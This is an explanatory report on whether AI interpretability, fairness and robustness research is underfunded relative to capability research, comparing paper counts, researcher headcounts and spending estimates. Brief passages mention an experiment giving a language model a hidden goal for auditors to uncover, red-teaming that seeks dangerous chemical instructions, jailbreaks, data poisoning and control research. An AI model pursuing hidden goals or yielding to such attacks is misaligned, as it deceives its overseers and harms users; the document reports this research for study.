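# Is research on AI interpretability, fairness and robustness underfunded relative to capability research?

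## What is being compared, and what "underfunded" can mean

Most artificial intelligence research aims to build more capable systems. A smaller body of research studies how those systems reach their outputs, whether they keep working under unusual or hostile conditions, and whether they treat people fairly. Researchers, funders and AI companies have argued for years about the balance between the two, and a common complaint is that the smaller body gets too little money, staff and computing power. The complaint is hard to check, partly because the people who make it count different things and partly because "underfunded" has more than one meaning.

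### The fields

Capability research mainly aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or with fewer resources. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University gives two examples of such work that it excludes from its count of safety research: a new variant of gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training) and a model design that needs less training data.

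Interpretability is research into how a model arrives at its outputs. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) contrasts older work, which could show roughly which parts of an input had the most effect, with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to give a fuller causal account of the computations between input and output. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested such tools. One group gave a language model a hidden goal, and other researchers had to find it, partly by examining the model's internals. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) points out that some interpretability researchers want to deploy systems safely, while others want a complete science of neural networks.

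Robustness is how well a model keeps working under unusual inputs, changed conditions or deliberate attack. To test a model against attack, researchers first write a "threat model", which describes the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. In a red-teaming project, they then play the attacker. For example, they might pose as malicious users of a chatbot, try to extract instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and record which attempts succeed.

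Fairness research detects, measures and tries to reduce unjustified differences in how a system treats groups or individuals. In a well-known 2019 study, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that a health algorithm already in use referred too few Black patients for care.

Alignment research tries to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. One proposal, debate, is meant for systems that know more than their human supervisors. The system answers a question, a second system (often a copy of the first) attacks the answer, and the first defends it over several rounds. The hope is that the supervisor can judge who won even if she can't judge the answer directly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a way to test such schemes today, using a subject where the model knows more than the supervisor but less than an expert. The expert then checks whether the supervisor got what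 she wanted.

"Safety-relevant research" here covers interpretability, robustness and fairness, as well as alignment where a source groups it with them. The boundaries between these areas are not fixed. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) reports one scheme that places robustness, interpretability and ethics under alignment, and another that treats robustness as a separate problem.

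### Papers, people, money and compute

Comparisons between the two sides usually count published papers, researchers, money or computing power ("compute"). These four measures can give very different results, even within one organisation. For example, a hypothetical company has 500 researchers, each costing $1 million a year, and spends $1.5 billion a year on research compute. Fifty of the researchers do safety-relevant work and use $30 million of the compute. They produce 20 of the company's 40 papers that year, because the company does not publish most of its capability results.

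| Measure | Whole company | Safety-relevant part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| People | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Money | $2.0 billion | $80 million | 4% |
| Compute | $1.5 billion | $30 million | 2% |

All four shares are correct. The money share is an average of the shares for people and compute, weighted by their portions of the budget. Salaries make up a quarter of the budget and compute three quarters, so the money share is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. The more of its research budget a company spends on compute, the closer its money share is to its compute share.

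Suppose the company now doubles its capability researchers' compute from $1.47 billion to $2.94 billion and changes nothing else. The safety team's share of compute drops to about 1% and its share of money to 2.3%, while its shares of people and papers stay the same. The team still has all its resources, so it is no worse off if we ask only whether it can carry out its projects. Someone who thinks safety work must keep pace with capabilities will still call the change a deterioration.

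Each measure also has its own limitations. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a count posted on LessWrong in 2026, covers papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences and warns that a large part of safety work appears elsewhere, in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. Headcounts depend on which jobs qualify. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, so including non-technical work nearly doubles the total.

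### Three claims behind one word

Someone who calls safety-relevant research underfunded may mean only that it gets a small share of total AI research funding. Counting can settle this descriptive claim once people agree on what to count. A stronger claim is that society spends less on this research than would be best. A third claim is that an additional dollar would do more good in safety-relevant research than in capability research.

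Let *S* be spending on safety-relevant research and *C* spending on capability research. Let *b*<sub>S</sub> and *b*<sub>C</sub> be the dollar value of the benefit to society from one more dollar spent on each. Assume that funders fund the best projects first, so returns diminish.

- The share is small: *S* / (*S* + *C*) is low.
- Spending is below the best amount: *b*<sub>S</sub> > 1, so a further dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of good.
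- The next dollar does more good here: *b*<sub>S</sub> > *b*<sub>C</sub>.

The first line uses safety's share but not the benefits, and the last two don't use the share, so a count of papers or dollars can't by itself establish the stronger claims. Suppose there are only four possible safety projects, each costing $10 million, with social values of $50 million, $30 million, $12 million and $6 million. The best policy is to pay for the first three and skip the last. If capability spending is $3 billion, safety should then get about 1% of the total. Now suppose there are a hundred projects worth $50 million each, funders pay for only three, and capability research also gets $30 million. Safety's share is half, yet 97 projects worth five times their cost go unfunded.

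Either of the two stronger claims can also be true without the other. Suppose funders have paid for only two of the four projects, and the next one would return $12 million on $10 million. Spending is then below the best amount, but if the next capability project would return $20 million on the same outlay, the next dollar does more good there. Conversely, if another safety dollar would return 60 cents and another capability dollar 30 cents, the safety dollar does more good, even though both return less than they cost.

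People who cite a small share are probably relying on diminishing returns. If a field has had little money, its best projects may still be unfunded. That is a reasonable presumption, but it requires that such projects exist and that there are people to carry them out (the field's absorptive capacity). It also requires some view of what capability research is worth. If someone thinks that faster progress in capabilities raises the risk of catastrophe, *b*<sub>C</sub> may be negative, and nearly any useful safety project would then be a better use of money. Someone who expects large medical or economic gains from better AI may instead think *b*<sub>C</sub> is very large. These two could agree on every figure in the table above and still disagree about where the next dollar should go. Private investors' choices do not settle the question either, since safety research may be a public good whose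 benefits go largely to people who never paid for it. Some projects also serve both aims, so their cost belongs in both *S* and *C*.

Survey questions often fail to separate the claims. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, asked how much the tech industry, academia and governments should prioritise safety research relative to today, with answers from "much less" to "much more". A respondent who picks "more" presumably thinks current effort is below the best amount. The question did not mention what should get less priority in exchange, so the answer is only weak evidence about where the next dollar should go.

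### What goes on top of the fraction, and what goes underneath

Even the modest claim about shares depends on which total is used. Suppose a country spends $100 million on safety grants, $1.9 billion on all other AI research and $98 billion on data centres. Safety's share is 5% if the total includes only research, but 0.1% if it also includes data centres.

Comparing research spending only with other research spending is the fairer way to judge how a country divides its research effort. The full cost of data centres overstates spending on capability research because data centres also serve customers, and a sum of grants understates spending on safety research because it leaves out the safety staff whom companies pay themselves. Including hardware still makes sense for someone worried about the overall push towards more powerful AI, since hardware adds to that push whether or not it counts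 as research. But the tiny percentage that results is misleading when presented as a finding about research budgets.

Ratios quoted in public debate tend to come without the totals behind them. DLD News' *AI Ethics* quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris on a "thousand-to-one gap" between money for scaling AI capabilities and money for "making AI safe or defending society". A podcast summary, Shortform's *#1079*, attributes a ratio of 2,000 to one to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The two could easily be compatible, since Harris includes money for defending society and the figure attributed to Russell covers only making AI safe. But nobody can tell without the underlying sums, so neither ratio deserves much weight.

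Real counts of papers show the same effect. ETO found that safety made up 2% of AI research worldwide and 5% of papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024). The LessWrong count gives 8.3% for 2026, even though it defines safety much more narrowly. It puts fairness, and most work on reliability and explanation, into separate classes, whereas ETO includes robustness, explainability, alignment and bias. ETO also counts far more articles. Its *AI safety* lists 11,829 from 2019 to 2024 with at least one American author and puts them at 21% of the world total, which implies roughly 56,000 worldwide. The LessWrong count found 2,328 over a slightly longer period. Its percentage is higher because it divides by the output of three selective conferences instead of the world's AI literature, and because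 it is for a later year, after a period of fast growth.

The top of the fraction is just as movable. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences into AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explanation, and everything else. Under the scope rules, work on how a language model withstands attack is safety, while the same kind of work on a narrow image-recognition model is reliability. Interpretability counts as safety if it yields general insight into how models represent things or reason, but as ethics if it explains a decision to the person affected. Fairness goes mostly to ethics. On these rules safety made up 6.4% of accepted papers in 2025 and ethics 6.0%, so a reader who wants fairness on the top of the fraction can nearly double the figure by adding the classes together. (Not all of the ethics class is fairness research. Privacy alone takes up more than a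 fifth of it.)

The wording of a search can also affect what gets counted without readers noticing. An early count, *AI safety* (2020), included fairness, interpretability and robustness under AI safety, but its search for fairness papers required the word "ethics" alongside terms such as "bias" or "discrimination", so it could miss a purely technical paper on biased classifiers.

### Two complaints with different rivals

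These definitions differ for historical reasons. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe two communities that both warn of insufficient investment but mean different things by it. Fairness research belongs to a tradition that draws on critical theory, the social study of technology and applied ethics. It grew out of evidence that deployed systems were already discriminating, for example in face analysis and health care. The other tradition began with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that a future superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into a technical agenda that included robustness to changed conditions.

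Researchers concerned with catastrophe compete with capability research for money and talent, and fairness researchers compete with both. Roytburg and Miller use the term "distraction argument" for the claim that a focus on unlikely but enormous future harms draws talent, funding and attention away from harms that marginalised people suffer now. The usual reply is that the future harms are more serious. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that he considers bias and discrimination a less serious threat than the prospect of machines replacing humans as the most intelligent beings. There is also a complaint from the engineering side that calls for justice or inclusivity can be too vague to build into a model, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument.

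Each side tends to count its own work. The 2021 survey of machine-learning researchers listed interpretability, robustness and alignment as examples of safety research, but not fairness. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the co-authorship links in their network of safety and ethics researchers stayed within one camp, which probably reinforces the tendency. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to end the separation by defining AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including bias. They argue that a field's boundaries influence which projects get priority and which experts policymakers hear.

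Their definition is a good guide to priorities, but counting papers by it would hide differences in growth between the areas it combines. Silva's safety and ethics classes together made up 5.1% of accepted papers in 2020 and 12.4% in 2025. About four fifths of that rise came from the safety class, and only 8 of its 2,182 papers over the whole period mention race. Silva's scope rules partly explain these figures, because they put most work on social bias in the ethics class. Even so, the combined share more than doubled, and a fairness researcher could find that most of the increase was in other areas.

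## Counting research papers

Papers are the easiest part of research to count, because conferences and journals publish lists of what they accept. The lists also go back far enough to show how the share of safety-relevant work has changed.

### Three conferences, 2019 to 2026

The 2026 count of conference papers covers all 55,794 papers that three large machine-learning conferences have accepted since 2019: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The classes are "AI safety", which is for work on frontier systems and on misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

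| Year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The last percentage excludes NeurIPS 2026, which has not yet taken place. This probably makes little difference, because the safety share has been similar at all three conferences.

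The number of safety papers grew 111-fold while the total number of papers accepted by the conferences grew a little over fourfold, so the safety share grew 25-fold. The model found only nine safety papers in 2019, and if it missed another nine that year, the true multiple is half as large. The rise since 2022 is more reliable. The conferences accepted about 103 other papers for every safety paper in 2022, and 11 in 2026. Other research also grew over that period, from 4,950 papers to 10,980, even though the 2026 count is missing one conference.

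Part of the rise comes from defining the safety class to cover only frontier systems. Adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) was the largest safety subfield between 2020 and 2022, yet the whole class held only 105 papers from those years. Attacks on image classifiers were already a busy research subject, so the language model presumably put most of that work under reliability. A class limited to frontier systems was bound to be nearly empty before chatbots became widespread and to fill up afterwards. The table is good evidence that many more researchers now study the safety of frontier models, but much weaker evidence that machine learning researchers as a whole have become more interested in robustness.

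Interpretability overtook adversarial robustness in 2023 and is the largest subfield over the whole period, with 657 papers, or 28% of the safety class. Training models to behave as intended comes next with 457. Adversarial robustness has 298 papers and red-teaming 286. Both study how models stand up to attack, so robustness, broadly defined, has at least 584. Only nine papers concern control, which tries to limit the damage a model could do even if it were misaligned, and only five concern "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the fault. Much of the work on such subjects probably comes out as preprints and blog posts instead.

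The team's summary breaks down only the safety class, but other counts cover fairness. Silva's ethics class, which includes most fairness research, grew from roughly 4.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.0% in 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts leading-conference papers on "responsible AI", a category that includes fairness and explainability. These rose by 29%, from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024, while accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose by 35%. The two sets of conferences may differ, but responsible AI seems at best to have kept pace with the field. Fairness research started from a much higher base than frontier safety and has grown far more slowly.

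Some papers belong to both AI ethics and AI safety, but a classifier that allows one label per paper has to count them under only one. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) mapped 3,550 papers from the two fields and argued that "bridging problems", which concern both communities, offer one of the best ways to bring them together.

### Who writes the new safety papers

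The team also searched the full text of the safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each hit was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. About 600 of some 2,300 papers had a real connection. The share fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 16% in 2026 (150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve). The team estimates that its search missed about a tenth of affiliations, but including them would still leave the 2026 share below 18%. Most of the recent growth has therefore come from researchers with no visible link to the listed organisations and funders.

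Among philanthropic funders, one name dominates. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long supported AI safety, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, against 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Among organisations, the order depends on how one gives credit. Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, but company researchers often join projects that other people lead. When the team credited each paper to a single leading organisation, MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, came first with 48. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, had 46 and Google DeepMind 42. (Mila's figure is probably too high, because the classifier was more lenient with organisations that are not companies.)

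Universities, public science agencies and companies outside the list presumably paid for the other 804 papers of 2026. A tally of dedicated safety grants would miss nearly all of that money and understate the field's funding. But researchers without dedicated funding may prefer subjects that are easy to publish or close to their earlier work, in which case they add little to a subject like control. The team recommends improving the quality and relevance of existing researchers' work, instead of only adding papers and people.

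### Georgetown's count of the world's AI literature

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) estimated that safety made up about 2% of all AI research. Staff at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which ETO is part of, first labelled articles by hand, revising their definition of safety research over several rounds. ETO then wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, for guessing whether an article is about safety. It kept the rules that were right about at least 74% of the articles they flagged, used them to roughly label a training set, and trained a classifier on it. It then ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in its database, which according to Semafor holds 260 million scholarly articles of all kinds.

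The definition is deliberately broad. It covers research that aims to make AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real use, including some work on human-computer interaction and user training. It includes attempts to build a particular conception of fairness into a system, but usually excludes philosophical argument about what fairness is, as well as most privacy research. The prominent, fast-growing clusters that ETO picked out included algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.

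ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the following year's edition, warns that the classifier sometimes produces false positives. These matter more when the target is rare. If the classifier wrongly counted one in 200 articles unrelated to safety as safety research, those articles would make up about a quarter of the safety total.

ETO found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, and the yearly number grew by 315%, or slightly more than fourfold. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, AI research as a whole more than doubled in the same period. The yearly safety share must therefore have risen, perhaps by nearly a factor of two, but the 2% figure doesn't show this because it is an average over the whole period. In the later edition, which covers 2018 to 2023, ETO found about 45,000 safety articles and again a share of about 2%.

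ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* then updated the data to cover 2019–2024. The country figures below combine the tables in *AI safety* with those on ETO's page for AI as a whole. The last column comes from simple division.

| Country | All AI articles | Growth | Safety articles | Growth | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 35% | 11,829 | 66% | 4.5% |
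| China | 459,932 | 119% | 6,772 | 365% | 1.5% |

The share of AI research devoted to safety rose by nearly a quarter in the United States between 2019 and 2024, and roughly doubled in China.

ETO's country shares imply roughly 1.85 million AI articles worldwide, so the 56,000 or so on safety make up about 3%. ETO's editions do not make a reliable series, so the share may not have risen from 2%. The 2017–2022 edition implies about 12,000 safety articles with American authors and the 2018–2023 edition about 13,500, but the newest edition has only 11,829, even though American output was growing. ETO has probably revised its database or the way it identifies affiliations. The growth rates within the newest edition are better evidence of the trend.

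Semafor pointed out that CSET had received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, which has an interest in showing that safety research is neglected. That interest is hard to see in ETO's choices, though, because ETO defined safety broadly, and a narrow definition would have produced a smaller percentage. Semafor also raised a better objection, that 30,000 papers in a few years sounds like a lot for such a young technology, but whether it is enough depends on how much is left to find out.

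### Why 2% and 8.3% are compatible

The conference count's later years and selective venues both help explain why it reaches 8.3% while ETO's reaches only 2%, but the years matter more. From 2019 to 2024, the three conferences accepted 31,566 papers, of which 585 were about safety. That is 1.9%, lower than the share of about 3% that ETO's broader definition gives for the same years.

| Definition | Literature | Years | Share |
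|---|---|---|---|
| Broad (ETO) | World, in English | 2017–2022 | about 2% |
| Broad (ETO, by arithmetic) | World, in English | 2019–2024 | about 3% |
| Frontier safety only | Three conferences | 2019–2024 | 1.9% |
| Frontier safety only | Three conferences | 2019–2026 | 4.2% |
| Frontier safety only | Two conferences | 2026 | 8.3% |
| Safety and ethics (Silva) | Ten conferences | 2020 | 5.1% |

The choice of venue also affects the count. Silva's figure for 2020 is 5.1%, but it would be about 4% without privacy research, which ETO mostly excludes. That is still twice ETO's figure for 2017 to 2022, even though ETO also counts work on explanation and reliability that Silva put in other categories. The share of this research therefore seems to be at least twice as high at selective conferences as in the world's AI literature. A narrow definition lowers the conference figure and selective venues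 raise it, so the two effects partly cancel for 2019 to 2024.

The final step, from 1.9% to 8.3%, is due to growth. The 2% figure is out of date as a description of the field because it is an average over years that ended before most of that growth. The 8.3% figure covers only two prestigious conferences and leaves out most research on fairness.

### Companies and universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a study for the Social Science Research Council, got a higher figure than either. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 of them, or 12.5%, as safety and reliability research.

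They sorted the papers in two stages. First they kept every paper whose title or abstract contained a word from a list, which included "fairness" and "interpretability" but also "evaluation", "testing" and "control". About half passed. A language model from OpenAI then rejected most of those and put the rest into eight categories. The scope is generous, since the category for testing and evaluation includes performance benchmarking, and the one for alignment includes making systems functional and helpful, which companies selling chatbots would do anyway.

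To compare institutions, Strauss and colleagues divided each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Counted this way, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The universities published more of these papers, 438 against the companies' 255.

The companies' higher share of published safety papers doesn't show that they care more about safety than universities do, because they may be withholding other research. The five companies' combined published research seems to have declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and Strauss and colleagues cite press reports that DeepMind may be holding work back for competitive reasons. Withholding capability results raises the published safety share without any extra safety research. If the five companies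 had withheld just 550 or so papers on other subjects, their true share would be the same as the universities'. Strauss and colleagues also think that companies have reasons to keep quiet about harms from their own products, which would lower the published share, and nobody outside the companies knows which effect is larger.

The papers' subjects are more informative than the totals. Company research is concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation. According to the study's summary, "only" academics give attention to ethics and bias, though its discussion of the data claims just that the subject is far more prominent at universities. The pattern is similar for harms that appear once a product is in use. Universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, but 53 to the companies' 8 on misinformation and 53 to 9 on medical uses. The searches used short keyword lists,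 so the exact ratios are unreliable. Still, gaps that large suggest that research on fairness and everyday harms depends on universities in a way that alignment research does not. This dependence also matters for the research's influence, since university papers in the sample averaged 22 citations each, compared with 78 for company papers.

### What a share of papers leaves out

Paper counts most obviously omit company work that is never published. OpenAI did not appear as a major contributor in ETO's 2024 study, and Semafor's reporter noted that technology companies would say they build safety into their ordinary work. An engineer may spend a year making a chatbot harder to trick, which is robustness work, or making it faster, which is capability work, and publish nothing. Since companies have strong commercial reasons to hide new capabilities, the missing work probably includes more capability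 research than safety research.

Counting papers also leaves out what each one cost. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that every MATS fellow receives $12,000 worth of computing power, and that some have spent much of it on building a single dataset. The resulting paper counts the same as one that introduces a new large language model, whose training may have cost thousands of times as much. If capability papers are on average more expensive, a field with 8% of the papers has less than 8% of the money.

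Quality is harder to measure. Citations are a crude measure, and safety research does well on them. In ETO's data for 2018 to 2023, the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16. But citations reflect popularity as well as merit, and researchers have not found a good substitute. The forum post also used Claude to score papers for novelty and applicability, but warned readers not to rely much on the scores. The team behind the conference count considered rating each paper's relevance to existential risk, but saw that language models did this poorly and that even human judges could disagree.

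People can disagree widely about how much different papers are worth. Some members of the dedicated safety community have guessed that their side does about 70% of the field's work by value. If that held for the papers of 2026, the 150 papers with a tracked connection would each be worth, on average, more than twelve of the others. That seems implausibly high to me, and the people guessing have an obvious interest, but a funder who believed it would see far less growth in the conference table than one who counted every paper equally.

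The number of papers also does not show whether the research has worked. Stanford HAI's 2025 report notes that models have improved on standard tests of bias. It also notes that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet still disproportionately associated negative terms with Black people and favoured men for leadership roles, even though their developers had tried to curb explicit bias. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds that nobody has the standardised data needed to track progress in fairness and explainability over time.

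## Counting researchers

A headcount includes people who never publish, so it can capture some of the company work that paper counts miss. But nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, and most published figures are one person's estimate.

### The 2022 and 2025 headcounts

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates a total of 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) from a list of organisations. Its author found the organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and based each one's figure on its staff page, LinkedIn presence and publications. The author called these figures intuitive guesses. They add up to 620 technical FTEs at active organisations and 489 non-technical ones, which the author rounded to 600 and 500.

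The same author estimated that there were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs in 2022. That edition gave a low and a high figure for every organisation. For technical staff, the low figures add up to 99 and the high ones to 558, so the central estimate of 277 was imprecise. The 2025 edition has no such ranges.

On these figures, technical staff doubled in three years and non-technical staff grew fivefold, but the non-technical increase is partly due to a longer list. The twelve non-technical organisations that appear in both editions grew from 76 FTEs to 166. Ten others, with 107 FTEs in 2025, already existed before 2022 but were missing from the earlier list. Technical staff may have more than doubled, because the 2022 total included 80 people who belonged to none of the listed organisations, such as independent researchers and doctoral students. The 2025 list has no such catch-all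 entry, although it does include the MATS fellowship and a few individuals.

The author assigned each technical organisation to a single research area. Adding up the entries for active organisations gives this breakdown:

| Research area | FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical safety | 210 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour) | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 82 |
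| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| Eleven smaller areas | 60 |

The entries add up to 624, slightly more than the stated total. They include Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. The author agreed that this was a mistake, and the copy of the analysis on LessWrong gives a total of 604.

### Interpretability, robustness and fairness

The 122 FTEs are not a true headcount of interpretability researchers, because the author assigned whole organisations to single areas. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, but Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists thirteen safety-related teams at Anthropic, only one of which is the interpretability team. All 30 of Google DeepMind's FTEs are in the miscellaneous row, although it also has an interpretability team.

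Other figures for interpretability are just as rough. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), a page on the website of the same Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, estimates 30 to 60 FTEs for one approach. That approach applies fairly simple tools to concrete safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model. Robert Wiblin, who interviews researchers for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote that mechanistic interpretability had grown from "a handful of researchers" to hundreds within five years. He gave no count, but the other two figures make "hundreds" plausible.

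There seems to be no separate headcount for robustness. The 2025 analysis puts adversarial robustness and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) under miscellaneous work, together with several unrelated subjects. The AI security row covers a related area, but its 21 FTEs come from five small organisations. Arb Research estimated 10 to 50 FTEs for "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but that range is wide and unlearning is only related to robustness.

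Nobody seems to have counted fairness researchers either. The 2022 edition defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk and explicitly excluded AI bias. The 2025 lists include a few institutes that also study present-day harms, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, but classify them under governance. There must be a fair number of fairness researchers, since Silva found nearly as many ethics papers as safety papers at ten conferences in 2025. Many presumably work in ordinary university departments, which a list of safety organisations would not include. The estimate that about a thousand people work on AI safety therefore includes almost no fairness researchers.

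### Objections to the count

The main objection came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a group at the University of California, Berkeley. He argued that the analysis measures how many people work at organisations that call themselves safety organisations, so it misses academics who work on safety without using the label. He also thought that it left out many Chinese groups, including some that call themselves safety groups, and suggested that American "responsible AI" initiatives might belong on the list. Even for CHAI, the analysis counted 10 FTEs where he would have said 18.

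The author accepted most of this and gave the example of someone who considers herself a language-model researcher and divides her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. She does safety work, but the analysis doesn't count her. The author considered adding an "other" row for such people. Earlier, replying to a forum user called Vaipan, the author had already suspected that safety research in universities was growing faster than the new organisations, which would make the true number much higher.

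The lists also overcount some researchers. The non-technical list has 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there pointed out that the centre covers a wide range of ethics and humanities topics, and guessed that perhaps a quarter of it was relevant to the risks of very powerful AI. The author offered to lower the figure. The CHAI researcher still expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting. I think he is right, because overcounting can only happen for organisations on the list, while the number of people left off has no obvious limit.

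Another reader noticed that the estimates for past years keep rising. In 2022 the author estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but the 2025 edition put the number above 100. The reader argued that if the author keeps discovering people who have been in the field for years, the current figure is probably too low as well, and the true number might be one and a half to two times as high. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

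The author gave two reasons for the revision: the new list is longer, which supports the reader's argument, and the method changed. The 2022 edition assumed that each organisation started small and grew steadily to its current size, while the 2025 edition gives it its current size from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. The author agreed that this makes the early figures too high. Some of the upward revision therefore comes from the change in method and is not evidence of how many people the list misses today.

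The same shortcut distorts the growth rate, because growth looks too slow if the early figures are too high. The 2025 edition estimates that technical FTEs grew by 21% a year, while the 2022 edition, with its more realistic assumption, estimated 28%.

### Safety staff at the largest companies

A newer count, covering only company staff, appears in Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March 2026. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees (3.4%) at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Arb Research gave similar figures for five large companies, with safety teams making up less than 5% of all staff in the highest case and less than 1% in the lowest.

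Olson's figure is much higher than the 105 FTEs (85 technical and 20 non-technical) that the 2025 analysis lists at the same companies, with no entry for xAI. Hiring can't explain most of the gap, since the analysis lists 25 FTEs at OpenAI and Mentat cites reports of roughly 200 only half a year later. The larger figures more likely cover more kinds of job. Mentat notes that the column does not define a safety role, and that alignment research, red-teaming, policy and "trust and safety" are different jobs. At most companies, trust and safety means dealing with abuse of a product, and some of that work, such as moderating accounts, involves no research.

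Another weakness of the percentage as a measure of research priorities is that the 11,000 employees include people in sales, law and administration. If half of the employees were researchers, including all 373 safety staff, nearly 7% of researchers would work on safety.

### Estimates of several thousand

Replacing the 105 company FTEs with Olson's 373 would raise the 2025 total from 1,100 to about 1,370. Some people think the true number is larger still. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, was "pretty confident", based on his knowledge of the organisations, that thousands of people, but not tens of thousands, were working on misalignment alone. He said 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) but had not published them. Sulzhenko's *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes a similar estimate, apparently from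 80,000 Hours, of "a few thousand people" who focus on the most important risks from very powerful AI.

Neither estimate comes with a list that others could check, so both are weaker evidence than the 2025 analysis in that respect. But they are meant to include people whom a list of organisations leaves out, and this group is probably large. If each of the 804 conference papers from 2026 with no visible link to a safety organisation or funder took half a person-year, those papers alone would represent about 400 FTEs, not counting work published elsewhere or not at all.

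Some of the difference also depends on what counts as safety research. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 FTEs work on "iterative alignment", adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on feedback about its outputs. The teams that do this at AI companies also make the models more useful and pleasant to talk to. Adding all of these FTEs would nearly double the technical total of the 2025 analysis. Whether to include them depends on how far their work can be separated from building a better product.

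Even careful estimates span very wide ranges. Around the time of the 2022 edition, one estimator tried several methods. Reworking that edition's list gave 110 to 552 technical FTEs with 90% confidence, and another method gave 125 to 1,848. For today's total, technical and non-technical, a range of one thousand to several thousand people seems about as precise as the evidence allows.

### The 100,000 capability researchers

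People who quote these headcounts often compare them with a figure of 100,000 capability researchers. That figure goes back at least to a 2022 Twitter thread in which Todd estimated that there were about 100 safety researchers and more than 100,000 people working on capabilities. He later said he had written the thread off the top of his head.

A widely read essay on the Effective Altruism Forum then gave an argument for the figure. It cited ICML's 2021 attendance of 30,000 and concluded that the whole field plausibly had at least 100,000 researchers. The step from 30,000 to 100,000 was a guess, and the attendance figure was unusually high. ICML was virtual that year, which Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) gives as the likely reason for a spike in attendance. Attendance at NeurIPS, another large conference, followed a similar pattern,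 with 13,000 attendees in 2019, 22,823 at its virtual meeting in 2020, and 15,390 in 2022, when it met in New Orleans (NeurIPS, 2025).

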